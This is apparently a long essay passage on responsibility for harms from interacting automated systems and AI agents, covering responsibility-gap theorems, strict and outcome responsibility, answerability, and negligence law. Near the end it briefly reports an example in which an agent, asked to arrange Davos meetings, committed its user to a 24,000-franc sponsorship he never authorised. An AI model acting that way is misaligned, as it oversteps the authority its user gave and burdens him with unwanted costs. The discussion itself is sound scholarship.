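Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, use a weaker test, under which a person is responsible for an outcome if he helped cause it and could have done something less likely to contribute to it. If the first firm knows that the second program picks 1 a.m. nine nights out of ten, and its own program picks 1 a.m. too, the first firm is responsible for the failure, because 2 a.m. was the safer choice. But if the second program is equally likely to pick either hour, the responsibility gap remains. Their own example is two friends who forget to say where they will meet and go to different places. Neither is responsible for the missed meeting, because neither had a better option.

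Braham and van Hees call such a case a *void*. They also describe a second problem, *fragmentation*, in which people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. For example, a hiring committee splits evenly between Alice, Ben and Charlie, and the chair's casting vote goes to Ben, who works in the same field as Alice and, like Charlie, is a man. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the choice of field, and the member who voted for Charlie is partly responsible for the choice of a man. Braham and van Hees prove that a decision procedure can rule out both voids and fragmentation only if it has a dictator, someone who can force any outcome whatever the others do.

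Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than voids, because voids let culpable managers escape responsibility. That seems right for interactions too. Waddell & Reed might be answerable for the speed of its selling, and the share exchanges for having no common pause, without either being answerable for the whole crash. The theorem establishes only that some possible course of events has a void or fragmented responsibility, not that every crash does. It also assumes at least three possible outcomes and treats any set of them as a feature someone should be responsible for, which Braham and van Hees admit is demanding.

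Naumov and Tao prove a related result for yes-or-no decisions. When everyone knows all the earlier moves, a procedure leaves no gap if and only if it is an *elected dictatorship*, meaning that every possible course of events passes through a point at which one person could guarantee whichever answer they chose. It need not be the same person each time. For example, a dean who may either decide a question or pass it to a committee is responsible for the result in both cases. In the office building, the second firm is a dictator in this sense once its program can detect the first choice, because the firm can then make the alarm fail or keep it working.

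The theorem applies only when someone must be responsible for every outcome, good or bad, so it doesn't rule out assigning responsibility for harms without a dictator. In the American procedure for launching certain nuclear missiles, the president gives the order and two officers turn their keys simultaneously. If the missiles launch, all three are responsible, because any of them could have prevented it. If the missiles don't launch, nobody is responsible, because no one person could have guaranteed a launch. Naumov and Tao count the second case as a gap, but it wouldn't bother someone who worries only about wrongful launches.

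If only harmful outcomes matter, a procedure can avoid responsibility gaps without having a dictator. Jiang and Naumov imagine two factories that each hold 10 kilograms of a pollutant, when 15 kilograms will kill the fish in a river. Either can save the fish by not dumping, so if both dump, both are responsible, though neither could have killed the fish alone. The designer of an agent marketplace could likewise aim to ensure that at least one party can always stop the harm. But this property can be hard to check in a large system. Jiang and Naumov prove that, even when each party acts once and in a fixed order, checking for it belongs to a class of problems with no known method that is fast in every case.

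### Responsibility for the gap

Suppose instead that each factory holds 20 kilograms, so that either can kill the fish alone. The first factory decides whether to dump, and the second sees what it did before deciding. If the first dumps, the fish die and nobody is responsible in the strict sense. The first factory couldn't have guaranteed their survival, since the second might have dumped anyway, and the second couldn't have saved them once the first had dumped. But if the first had held back, the second would have been responsible for any deaths. Jiang and Naumov therefore call the first factory *second-order responsible*, meaning responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the deaths.

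A gap can remain at the second order too, and someone may be responsible for that gap. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* parties each act once, in turn, and the harm was avoidable, somebody is responsible at some order up to *n*. The usual alternative is to blame the smallest group that could have prevented the harm. In the office building, that group is both firms, and each can then blame the other.

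The idea extends informally to whoever sets the rules. If the building's manager could have let the second program see the first one's choice, she could have made sure someone would be responsible for a failure. If she could have assigned the hours and enforced them, she could have prevented the failure herself.

### Strategies that nobody knew

All these results depend on whether a party had a better option, but in an unpredictable interaction a party may have one and not know it. Naumov and Tao illustrate this problem with a game in which Alice holds out a long and a short straw and Bob draws one. One of the two draws would certainly have given him the result he wanted, but he couldn't tell which, so it would be odd to blame him for choosing wrongly. They therefore also require that the person knew which strategy would work. With that change, the match between gap-free procedures and elected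 dictatorships no longer holds.

The same requirement can clear the second firm in the office building. Suppose the firm sees the first program's choice but doesn't know whether the connection fails when backups run in the same hour or in consecutive hours. One hour is safe, but the firm doesn't know which, so it is not responsible even though it chooses last.

This excuse is too generous if the firm could have phoned the building's manager and asked. Counting the phone call as a move fixes this, because the firm then had a strategy it knew, which was to call first and choose afterwards. But this works only if the firm had some reason to think there was anything to ask about, and the mathematics can't show whether it did.

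The other theorems also assume well-informed parties. Jiang and Naumov assume that the parties know every earlier move and which combinations of moves cause harm, so their guarantee doesn't cover a factory that had no way of knowing its waste was poisonous. Braham and van Hees recognise "epistemic voids", in which everyone has a justified but false belief and nobody is responsible. They once argued that such voids were too peculiar to worry about in committees, but concede that the argument is not very convincing elsewhere.

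Acting as a group helps only if the members have something useful to tell one another. The two pharmacy chains did, so they may be responsible together for not talking. But suppose the high-frequency firms had pooled their programs in April 2010, run them together a thousand times under every condition they could think of, and seen no crash. If a crash had still followed in May, this organised, careful group would have had the same excuse as each of its members.

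## Responsibility without fault: creating the risk and owning the outcome

People who could not have known about a danger have an excuse, and so does a group whose members pooled everything they knew. The excuse protects them from blame, but they may still owe something to whoever was hurt.

Suppose two shops face each other across a narrow street. Each puts up an automatic sign that flashes three times a second, the most a common guideline allows, because faster flashing can cause seizures in some people. Both shopkeepers checked the street for other flashing lights before ordering, but the signs went up on the same afternoon. That evening the signs are out of step, so a woman walking between them sees six flashes a second. She has her first seizure, falls and breaks her wrist.

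If the shopkeepers took all the care that anyone could ask of them, neither deserves blame. But they put up the signs, and they did it to attract customers. Many philosophers and lawyers think this can be enough to make someone responsible. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Each shopkeeper chose to run a sign, which exposed passers-by to some chance of harm.
2. Each did so for gain.
3. Someone who exposes others to a chance of harm for gain takes on the harm if it comes about.
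4. The woman's injury came about through the signs.
5. So the shopkeepers are responsible for it, even if they were not at fault.

The same argument applies to anyone who deploys a trading program or an AI agent. Premise 3 is the controversial one. Tony Honoré, George Fletcher and Gregory Keating each defended a version of it, but they disagree about which risks count and whether "taking on" a harm means having to pay for it.

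### Honoré's bets

Honoré, a legal philosopher at Oxford, compared acting to placing a bet. A fruit grower who plants early and then has a mild spring gets high prices and a reputation for good judgment, though both are mostly due to the weather. Honoré thought that people who take credit for the results of good luck must also accept the results of bad luck as their own. He called this *outcome responsibility*. A *Book Review* of his *Responsibility and Fault* (1999) explains that, on this theory, intervening in the world is enough to make someone responsible, but not necessarily at fault.

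Honoré considered outcome responsibility fair because most people who can make sensible choices gain more from it over time than they lose. But he thought a legal duty to pay required something more, such as fault or an unusually dangerous activity.

Honoré's theory fits the high-frequency traders of 6 May 2010 quite well. They kept their profits from many afternoons they could not have predicted in detail, so they can't easily dismiss the crash as something that merely happened to them. Honoré would say it was partly their doing, but this alone would not oblige them to compensate anyone.

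It is harder to justify making blameless people pay for harm if they did not know beforehand what they would have to pay for. *Outcome Responsibility* (Zellentin, 2018) discusses past greenhouse gas emissions, which harmed people who had nothing to do with them. The usual arguments for making blameless people pay rely on social practices such as strict liability, but mill owners in 1850 had no practice of paying for climate damage. Firms that deploy AI agents today are different, because governments can tell them in advance what they will have to pay for.

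### Fletcher's test applied to trading

Honoré's theory covers nearly every harm that anyone causes. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, argues that victims are entitled to compensation only for harm from a *non-reciprocal risk*, one that is greater than, or different in kind from, the risk they imposed in return. People at home impose no risk on the planes that fly over them, so they can claim if one crashes into their house. Two planes in the same area endanger each other about equally, so if they collide, neither owner can claim without showing that the other was careless.

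Fletcher's reason is that everyone has a right to roughly the same security from risk. When someone with less than a fair share of that security gets hurt, compensation makes up for the shortfall. On this view, the people in the house have the same claim however useful flying is to society.

Suppose 20 trading firms run similar programs, and each program adds $1,000 a year to the expected losses of every other firm. Each firm then imposes $19,000 a year in expected losses on the others and bears $19,000 itself. In a bad year one firm may lose a million dollars and another nothing, but under the test the loser has no claim, because it exposed the others to the same risk.

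Each program also adds one cent a year to the expected losses of every ordinary saver. A saver bears 20 cents of risk in total and imposes almost none, so one who loses $4,760 has a claim. The firms may also have claims against one another if the risk between them stops being reciprocal. This would happen if one firm grew until its program added $10,000 to every other firm's expected losses, while theirs still added only $1,000 to its own.

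Not everyone who lost money on 6 May fits neatly into one of these groups. The man whose shares sold at $16.20 had placed a stop-loss order, which sells automatically when the price falls. Thousands of orders like his pushed prices down further, so he was not entirely a bystander. But his order for 200 shares imposed a tiny risk compared with an order for 75,000 futures contracts, so he probably still passes Fletcher's test, while a rival high-frequency firm probably does not.

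### When the risk-creator has an excuse

The second step in Fletcher's theory matters a lot for unpredictable harms. Even when the victim is entitled to compensation, the person who created the risk may have an excuse, and Fletcher accepts unavoidable ignorance as one. In *Smith v. Lampe*, a man heard a tugboat heading for the shore in dense fog and honked his horn to warn it. The captain, who was expecting a signal to guide him into port, steered towards the honking and ran aground. The man had no reason to know about the signal, and he did not have to pay.

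Fletcher finds the same excuse, under another name, in strict liability cases. In *Madsen v. East Jordan Irrigation Co.*, a company's blasting frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm into killing 230 of their young. People who blast are normally liable for the damage even if they are careful, but the Utah Supreme Court rejected the farmer's claim because nobody would have anticipated this reaction. In both cases, one party's ordinary conduct interacted with something hidden in the other's situation.

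The two shopkeepers seem to have this excuse too. The woman is entitled to compensation because she imposed no comparable risk on them, but making them pay would be unfair because their ignorance was unavoidable. Fletcher thinks her right survives even though she can't enforce it against them. He suggests that victims like her might have priority in a social insurance scheme over people hurt by risks that everyone imposes on everyone else. Non-reciprocal risk may therefore identify only who should be compensated for unforeseeable harm, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use it to decide who should pay.

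Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, argues that Fletcher's theory fails. If people must pay because they have taken more than their share of risks, she asks, why should ignorance excuse them? Someone who takes your umbrella, thinking it is his own, still has to give it back. She also asks why people should pay only when harm occurs, since the unfair advantage comes from taking the risk. On Fletcher's logic, they should pay a tax on the risk itself.

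Hurd also doubts that anyone can compare risks the way the theory requires. Suppose one neighbour keeps an ocelot, a wild cat that pounces from high places, and another hangs heavy safes over the pavement. Both impose "risks from above", but so does anyone who plays golf. She sees no principled way to decide how broadly to describe a risk before comparing it with another. This is less of a problem for 20 firms running similar programs, because their risks are alike on almost any description.

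Her more damaging objection for emergent interactions is that the size of a risk depends on the evidence people have, and she asks whose evidence should count. Fletcher's test therefore works better once a kind of harm has occurred a few times and people can estimate how often it happens.

In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, Slavny (2024) also rejects the test, arguing that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. Both matter in the case of the man with the stop-loss order. He could have used a stop-limit order, which does not sell below a chosen price, though it might not have sold at all. A passer-by could not have taken a similar precaution against the signs.

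### Keating on who gains and who suffers

In *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck* (2006), Keating argues that people who cooperate as equals should start from the assumption that those who benefit from a risky activity should bear its burdens in proportion to their benefit. Suppose a firm makes millions of glass bottles of fizzy drink and a few are sure to explode. Even if the firm is as careful as it should be, Keating thinks it unfair to leave the whole cost with the customer who happens to pick up one that explodes. The firm can compensate her and raise the price of every bottle by a tiny amount.

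This also reduces the role of luck. Keating retells a story by the philosopher Jeremy Waldron about two drivers who both glance at a shoe sale. One drives on without incident, and the other hits a motorcyclist and owes him $5 million, though their conduct was the same. Some harm is certain when millions of people drive, so Keating would treat it as a cost of driving and spread it among drivers.

Many savers gain from automated trading, since it can make shares cheaper to buy and sell. By Keating's argument, this doesn't mean they should accept the occasional loss. A victim who takes part in an activity shares its benefits, but not in proportion to a large loss that happens to fall on her. On this reasoning, spreading the man's $4,760 loss across a million trades, at less than half a cent each, would be fairer than leaving it all with him.

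Keating's argument applies only to activities that are large and regular enough for their costs to be predictable. In a world of isolated acts, he says, strict liability only moves a heavy loss from one unlucky person to another. The two shopkeepers' case is like this, unless all the users of flashing signs can share the cost. His argument is also about physical injury. Applying it to trading losses requires showing that losing savings is enough like losing the use of a hand, which is plausible for a pensioner but not for a hedge fund.

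Stephen Perry, another theorist of tort law, raised a difficulty that seems especially relevant to emergent interactions. Every accident arises from the interaction of two or more activities, so causation alone can't settle which activity should bear the cost. In the drug shortage, it could be the first chain's ordering, the second chain's ordering, or the wholesaler's practice of displaying its stock. Perry concluded that one has to ask who was at fault.

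Keating replies that the law already has other ways to assign accidents to activities. An employer pays for injuries that happen in the course of employment, whoever was at fault. Deciding what counts as "in the course of employment" takes judgment, but not about fault. In the same way, a court or a legislature could define "automatic ordering from a shared warehouse" as one activity and charge the shortage to everyone who takes part. That avoids the question of which chain caused the shortage, but somebody has to decide where the activity begins and ends, and too wide a boundary would include the clinic.

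### Whether knowing that something may go wrong is enough

Any theory that makes people responsible for the risks they create has to specify which risks they must have known about. Gardner's *Obligations and Outcomes in the Law of Torts* (2001) opens with the legal philosopher Alan Brudner's objection that every action carries some risk of injuring somebody, so if people wrong others whenever they happen to injure them, nobody has a right to do anything.

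Perry responded by narrowing Honoré's idea. *Tort Law and Responsibility* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2014) reviews his effort to base tort law on outcome responsibility, which goes back to *The Moral Foundations of Tort Law* (Perry, 1992). Perry holds that people are responsible for an outcome only if they were able to foresee it and take steps to avoid it. Suppose a guest switches on a hall light and a hidden wiring fault makes the neighbour's freezer stop, spoiling a winter's supply of fish. Honoré's theory makes the guest responsible for the loss, though she may not have to pay for it. Under Perry's theory, she is not morally responsible for the loss because she could not have foreseen it.

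Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, argues that people who hand tasks to such systems are not like this guest. In one of her examples, a robot helps elderly residents of a care home stand up. A resident, Tom, phrases his request unusually just as a noisy lawnmower passes the window. For no reason that anyone can discover, the combination makes the robot pull too hard and wrench his shoulders. Porter thinks the harm is attributable to the people who decided to delegate the lifting, both at the care home and earlier, in design and approval, even though they lacked control and knowledge at the time. Whether they are also to blame depends on whether they were negligent and whether the robot's purpose justified the risk.

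The guest had no reason to think about the wiring, but the people in the care home knew that the robot adapted to its users and that they could not predict everything it would do. Is knowing in general that something may go wrong enough to make them responsible?

This knowledge isn't enough to blame anyone. It also gives no reason to single out one party to pay, since everyone who uses a machine has it, and so does a manager who decides not to use one.

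But the knowledge is still a reason to take general precautions, such as the order limit that would have prevented the drug shortage. If such a precaution would have worked, Perry's two requirements are partly met. The second pharmacy chain could have foreseen that its program might place a very large order at a bad time, and could have prevented that.

Such precautions would not have helped with the signs. Each sign already kept to a limit, and an off switch is no use until someone sees the danger. Perry would probably say that the shopkeepers are not responsible for the woman's fall. On his view, then, knowing that something may go wrong should make deployers responsible only if they could have done something useful about it.

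### Control gaps

In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp deny that responsibility gaps exist. In their view, some harms are accidents for which blame isn't appropriate, and the others can be traced back to people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They would shift the discussion from blame to risk, arguing that the real problem is machines that impose more risk than is morally acceptable.

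A second paper by Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, *Artificial agents* (2024), defines a *control gap* as a mismatch between the causal control an agent has and the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. For example, the second pharmacy chain's program could take every remaining box of an antibiotic, but it could not consider whether a sick person elsewhere needed one.

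Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think people have a duty to close such gaps until the risk is acceptable. They could do this through human oversight, safety engineering or social control, or by making the machine a moral agent, though that is not yet an option for an ordering program. For the pharmacy chain, social control might be a rule, agreed across the trade, against emptying a warehouse.

The idea is harder to apply when each system is acceptable by itself. The two signs need better control only in combination, and neither shopkeeper is in charge of both. The duty then seems to belong to someone who can set rules for the whole street, such as the town council. Those rules would protect the next person who walks past, but they would not settle whether the shopkeepers owe anything to the woman who has already fallen.

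### The lorry driver

Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of someone who does harm without being at fault. A lorry driver runs over a child, and nothing he could reasonably have done would have prevented it. Williams observed that a bystander may be very sorry that the child died, but the driver also wishes that *he* had not done it and may want to make up for it. Williams called this feeling *agent-regret*. Thomas Nagel pointed out in his reply to Williams that it isn't guilt. If the driver had neglected to check his brakes, he would also blame himself.

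People usually try to comfort such a driver by telling him it wasn't his fault, but they would be shocked if he agreed at once and asked when he could have his lorry back. Several philosophers have tried to explain this reaction.

Susan Wolf thinks a driver who shrugs off the accident lacks a virtue. People with this virtue accept responsibility for a bit more than they strictly have to, much as generous people give more than they owe. David Enoch holds that the driver is not responsible immediately after the accident, but that he can and should make himself responsible by an act of will.

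Trystan Goetze applied a similar idea to AI in *Mind the Gap* (2022), arguing that computing professionals are "morally entangled" with the systems they design and should take responsibility for the harm these systems do, even when they do not deserve blame. A parent does something like this when she apologises to a neighbour whose window her small child has broken. The analogy is a little weaker when harm emerges from an interaction between systems, since each designer is entangled with only one of them. But if two children from different families broke the window by throwing stones that collided in the air, both parents should probably still apologise.

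Luciano Floridi's *Faultless responsibility* (2016) considers harms that arise from many actions that are neither good nor bad in themselves, which is close to the definition of an emergent interaction. Floridi proposes that everyone whose action was causally relevant should bear full responsibility by default, whatever they intended, though the default can be overridden. If everyone knows this rule in advance, each has a reason to find out what the others are doing. Hyungrae Noh develops this line of thought and argues that AI systems share the duty to correct errors, as described in BetaNews' *Researchers say traditional blame models don't work when AI causes harm*. But being able to help fix a fault doesn't give an AI agent a duty to do so, any more than it gives one to a spell-checker.

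Floridi's rule is good for getting a network repaired, but it is less convincing as an account of what individuals owe, because so many parties can be causally relevant to a harm. The company that supplied electricity to the two signs was causally relevant to the woman's fall, but it would be odd for her to ask the company for an explanation.

### Kiener's strict answerability

Maximilian Kiener proposes a condition that would exclude the electricity company. People are answerable for a harm, he argues, if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that type of harm. He calls this *strict moral answerability* because it applies even to those who fulfilled the duty. The lorry driver had a duty to guard against hitting people. He fulfilled it and hit a child anyway, so the child's parents may ask him to answer for it. The shopkeepers had a duty to guard against causing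 seizures, which is why they followed the guideline, so both are answerable to the woman.

Kiener builds on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. If a father promises his children a day at the beach but has to work instead, he still has a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them the next day. The driver's reason to protect pedestrians also still applies after the accident. He can no longer protect the child, so the next best thing includes facing the parents. Telling them that the death was just bad luck and had nothing to do with him would be disrespectful and a further harm.

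Some philosophers reject this. David Shoemaker thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the driver's judgment was fine. One could also fully agree with Kiener about how the driver should behave but explain it with Wolf's virtue or Enoch's act of will. Kiener calls his argument an inference to the best explanation and does not claim it is decisive.

If answering is a virtue, the woman with the broken wrist can only hope that the shopkeepers are good people, whereas if Kiener is right, she is entitled to an answer and can complain if they refuse. Victims are better off with that entitlement when the other party is a company whose lawyers advise it to say nothing.

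Kiener's account, like foreseeability, depends on how broadly one describes the harm, because the duty is to guard against a *type* of harm. The blasting company probably had a duty to guard against mother mink killing their young if the type is "damage caused by noise", but probably not if it is "animals harming their own offspring". An interaction that produced a new type of harm might leave nobody answerable. Kiener assumes that everyone involved with AI has a general duty to guard against the risks normally associated with it, and a new type of harm is by definition not one of those.

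### Too many people to ask

Kiener applies his account to a self-driving car that crashes in fog. Carol designed the car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes classifies a brief gap in the fog as a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well on wet surfaces. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener argues that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash. Similarly, if two people each shoot a man and it takes both bullets to kill him, each has partly caused the whole death rather than caused half of it.

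A smaller contribution may weaken the duty to answer but does not remove it. But Kiener excludes people who would have caused the harm only if someone else had not. If a third shop had a sign that would have triggered the same seizure ten minutes later, its owner has nothing to answer for. Likewise, people would have to answer only for actions that contributed to the fall on 6 May, not for the millions of others that might have started it.

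Engineers, testers, regulators, users, interface designers and safety consultants may all have contributed to a crash like Carol and Dan's, and all had duties to guard against one. Kiener therefore concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. He thinks this leads to a dilemma, because holding so many people answerable is impractical, but picking out only a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that someone could resolve the dilemma by volunteering to take responsibility. She would give others permission to hold her answerable, so it would not be unjust for them to do so.

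The dilemma seems real for a market with 15,422 trading accounts, but Kiener's own view makes it less severe, because he allows that people who bear more responsibility may be the right ones to approach first. If so, it would not be arbitrary to begin with Waddell & Reed, the 16 high-frequency firms and the exchanges. Asking for an explanation also burdens the person asked much less than punishment or a large bill would. Carol would have little reason to complain of injustice if she were asked how her software works before anyone had asked the tyre-maker.

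Kiener goes further and doubts that anyone would still need blame if a fair system of answering existed, unless the answers revealed a fault. Kiener may underestimate how much some victims want to see somebody punished, but an explanation may be the best an honest inquiry can offer. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* discusses how victims can make sense of what happened to them.

### What innocent deployers could say

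The woman with the broken wrist writes to both shops. Each truthfully replies that its sign flashed three times a second, as the guideline allows, but neither reply explains why she fell.

A proper answer would have to come from the shopkeepers together, or from someone with information from both. It would explain that the two signs had flashed at different times, so she had seen twice as many flashes as either shop intended. It would also tell her what the shopkeepers had changed and what each had checked beforehand, so that she could judge for herself whether they had been careful. They could write this in an afternoon if they were willing to talk to each other.

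Trading firms would find it harder to give a full explanation, because it might reveal their strategies. They could give their accounts in confidence to an investigator, who would publish only the combined story. Regulators did something similar after 6 May, when they used confidential records to explain the crash to the public. But an investor who reads the regulators' report still has not heard from the firms why they thought their programs were safe to run, and Kiener thinks only the firms can supply that. Similarly, the lorry driver's answer matters to the parents even if the police have already told them everything.

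When a bus brakes suddenly and a passenger knocks over a stranger's coffee, she says sorry, and the stranger would think it rude if she didn't. But people ordinarily apologise for having done wrong, so an apology without fault can seem false or empty. *Blameworthiness Without Culpability* treats the apologies that people expect after accidents as evidence about what moral responsibility is.

One test of whether an apology is empty is whether a stranger could have made it. A stranger can be sorry that the woman broke her wrist, but only the shopkeepers can acknowledge that their signs caused the injury, give her their reasons, and promise to run the signs differently. If they send her identical letters regretting "any inconvenience" and both signs are still flashing the next evening, their apologies are empty.

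Companies do not feel agent-regret, though the people who work for them may. A company can still provide the acknowledgement, explanation and change that make up most of an apology's value. Fear that a court will treat an apology as a confession often stops it from doing so. California's Evidence Code partly removes this fear. It bars the use of an expression of sympathy after an accident as evidence of liability, but still allows the use of an admission of fault. The rule covers accidents in which someone is injured or killed, so it would help the shopkeepers but not a trading firm that wanted to write to a man who had lost $4,760.

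## Negligence and duties fixed in advance

If the shopkeepers' letters don't satisfy the woman with the broken wrist, she can sue them. She would normally sue in negligence, and she would have to prove five things:

1. *Duty*: the shopkeepers owed people like her a duty to take care.
2. *Breach*: they took less care than reasonable people would have taken.
3. *Factual cause*: she would not have been hurt without that carelessness.
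4. *Proximate cause*, which English lawyers call *remoteness*: her injury is closely enough connected to the carelessness.
5. *Injury*: she suffered a harm that the law compensates.

She would probably fail to prove breach. Both shopkeepers followed the guideline and checked the street, and it is hard to name anything else a reasonable shopkeeper would have done.

Under US law, foreseeability matters to three of the five elements of negligence (Abungu 2026, *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*). For duty, most state courts ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, the risk or the person harmed. For breach, the jury considers how likely and how serious the foreseeable harm was, and what precautions were available. For proximate cause, the jury asks whether the injury was of the same general kind as the danger that made the conduct careless. Judges decide whether there was a duty, so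 a judge who finds none can end the case before a jury hears it.

### A parcel, an oil spill and a paraffin lamp

In 1924 railway guards in New York helped a man onto a moving train and knocked a parcel out of his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and some scales further along the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. New York's highest court rejected her claim in 1928. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that nothing about a plain parcel suggested danger to someone standing so far away, so the guards owed her no duty. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to everyone else, and that the court should decide whether her injury was too remote. When an AI interaction that no party could predict harms outsiders, they are often in Palsgraf's position, far from anything that looked dangerous.

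The leading English-law case on remoteness began in 1951, when the crew of the *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney harbour. Welding at a nearby wharf set the oil alight, and the wharf burned. The Privy Council, then Australia's final court of appeal, decided in 1961 that the ship's charterer did not have to pay for the fire. Damage from oil fouling the wharf was foreseeable, but on the evidence nobody could have been expected to know that this oil would burn on water.

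The owners of two other ships sued over the same fire and won in 1966, this time with evidence that a competent ship's engineer would have known of a slight chance of fire. The judges held that a reasonable person does not ignore even a slight chance of serious damage when removing it would cost nothing. In the first case, the wharf's owner had not wanted to argue that the fire was foreseeable, because its own welders had kept working above the oil. A deployer that sues another deployer has the same difficulty, because if the second pharmacy chain should have foreseen the drug shortage, perhaps the first should have too.

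In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh went for tea, leaving an open manhole under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. While two boys were exploring, a lamp fell in and the vapour exploded, badly burning one of them, aged eight. The House of Lords found for the boy even though no one could have foreseen the explosion, because his burns were the kind of injury a child might foreseeably suffer from a lamp.

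Soon afterwards the English Court of Appeal took a narrower view of foreseeable harm. A lid slid into a vat of molten chemicals in a factory, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a worker. A splash was foreseeable, but the judges refused to treat the eruption as a kind of splash. The worker would have had a much better case if they had described the harm as "burns from hot liquid".

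### One collision, described at three levels

Two firms deliver groceries by pavement robot. Each robot waits for anything in its way to pass, which works well with people, prams and dogs. When two robots from the same firm meet, they decide by radio which goes first, but the two firms use different radio systems. One day, two robots from different firms meet on a narrow pavement, and both wait. After six minutes, a woman in a wheelchair goes round them by the road, where a van hits her and breaks her leg.

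| Description of the harm | Was it foreseeable? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A robot on a pavement may lead to someone getting hurt | Yes | Foreseeability is no obstacle to her claim |
| Robots that wait for each other may block a pavement and force people into the road | Probably, to a firm that considered meeting a rival's robot | She wins if a reasonable precaution would have prevented it |
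| These two models will block this pavement for six minutes, and a van will hit a wheelchair user | No | The firms win |

The facts are the same in every row. Abungu points out that plaintiffs will describe the risk in general terms, while defendants will focus on the particular chain of events. No formula determines the right level of generality, but the middle description is the most useful here because it suggests a precaution, such as having a robot back up if nothing has moved for thirty seconds.

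A firm doesn't need a precise forecast to see that it should take a cheap precaution. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand expressed the test for breach as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Dividing by *L* gives the probability at which the precaution becomes worthwhile, *B*/*L*. Suppose it costs $2,000 to program the robots to back up, and an injury like the woman's costs $500,000. The firm should do it if the chance of such an injury over the robots' working life is above 0.4 per cent. If a full trial with every rival's robots costs $200,000, the chance would have to be above 40 per cent. A firm that has only a rough idea of the danger may therefore be careless for leaving out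 the program change but not for skipping the trial.

The formula assumes that the precaution would remove the whole risk. Not everyone agrees that injuries should be weighed against costs this way. Keating, who defends strict liability on grounds of fairness, also argues that people should prevent physical harm as far as they reasonably can, even if it costs more than the formula would justify.

### Abungu's case for broad duties

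When an autonomous AI agent injures someone and the victim sues its developer, the developer will say that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. Abungu replies that the developer made the agent unpredictable, and wants judges to settle in advance how specifically to describe an event when deciding whether it was foreseeable.

This argument builds on work by Andrew Selbst and colleagues on *abstraction choices*, decisions about what to leave out of a design problem. An engineer designing a coffee machine treats water and beans as inputs and coffee as the output, and ignores where the water comes from. Similarly, the developer of a large neural network sets a goal and lets training find the steps to reach it. Simpler systems, such as decision trees, are easier to understand but usually less accurate. Developers also choose to let agents act without anyone approving each step.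 Abungu thinks it unjust for a company to benefit from these choices and then use the resulting unpredictability as a defence.

At the duty stage, judges should therefore treat as foreseeable any personal injury from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of the developer's agent. (An agent is *misaligned* if it acts against what people intended.) This would change little in Oregon, where courts effectively presume a duty. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska also presume a duty but let policy reasons defeat the presumption, and Abungu would allow only extraordinary reasons, such as national security. The biggest change would come in states like New York, where courts examine the particular facts before finding a duty.

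In Abungu's example, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. The developer argues that the mistake came from an unforeseeable interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. A judge who looks closely at the facts might accept this and dismiss the case. If the judge asks only whether an agent's malfunction caused a personal injury, the family's case can continue. The developer can still try to persuade the jury that it took reasonable care or that the death was too remote.

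The argument about opacity does not apply to the pharmacy chains, because their rules are simple. But the coffee machine example suggests a way to extend it. The chains' programmers treated the wholesaler's stock as an input and ignored the other programs drawing on it. That omission was also a choice, and it contributed more to the shortage than any neural network could have.

One weakness is that for many tasks no transparent system works nearly as well as an opaque one, so the developer's choice may be between an opaque agent and no agent. Abungu answers a related objection, that opacity is intrinsic to the technology, by arguing that developers could reduce it a lot if they gave the problem more weight. Perhaps they could, but if the remaining complaint is that developers profit from a risk they can't remove, that seems to support strict liability more than negligence.

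According to Abungu, Maarten Herbosch thinks that negligence law needs only targeted refinements, and that a court can find a developer or user liable if a reasonable developer or user would have foreseen the category of harm. Gabriel Weil also proposes that courts consider the general risk, but when deciding proximate cause rather than duty.

One objection to all these proposals is that broad categories make everything foreseeable. "Malfunction", for example, covers almost anything an agent might do wrong. Keating and Dilan Esper argue that a duty to prevent unforeseeable injuries is unreasonably burdensome and unlikely to make anyone more careful, since people can't guard against what they can't anticipate. Abungu responds that foreseeability would still limit liability at the later stages, and that a broader duty might encourage general precautions, such as more transparent models.

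That addresses the worry about unlimited liability, but the jury still has to decide how to describe the harm. A broad category of harm can establish that the robot firms owed the woman some care. She must also show what they should have done, and the thirty-second rule is more useful for showing that than the word "malfunction".

### Logs, several defendants and AB 316

Yao (2026) objects in *Acting with AI* that foreseeability in general also doesn't settle how to divide fault among several parties. Yao proposes that courts instead use the log of what the user and the agent did to find where the agent departed from its task. In one example, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos, and overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A court could see from the log that he had authorised the agent to contact people but had never agreed to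 a payment of that size.

This works less well for emergent interactions, because there may be no such departure. The logs of both robots would show them waiting, as their owners intended. The logs would help explain the blocked pavement, but a court would still have to decide whether either firm should have planned for it.

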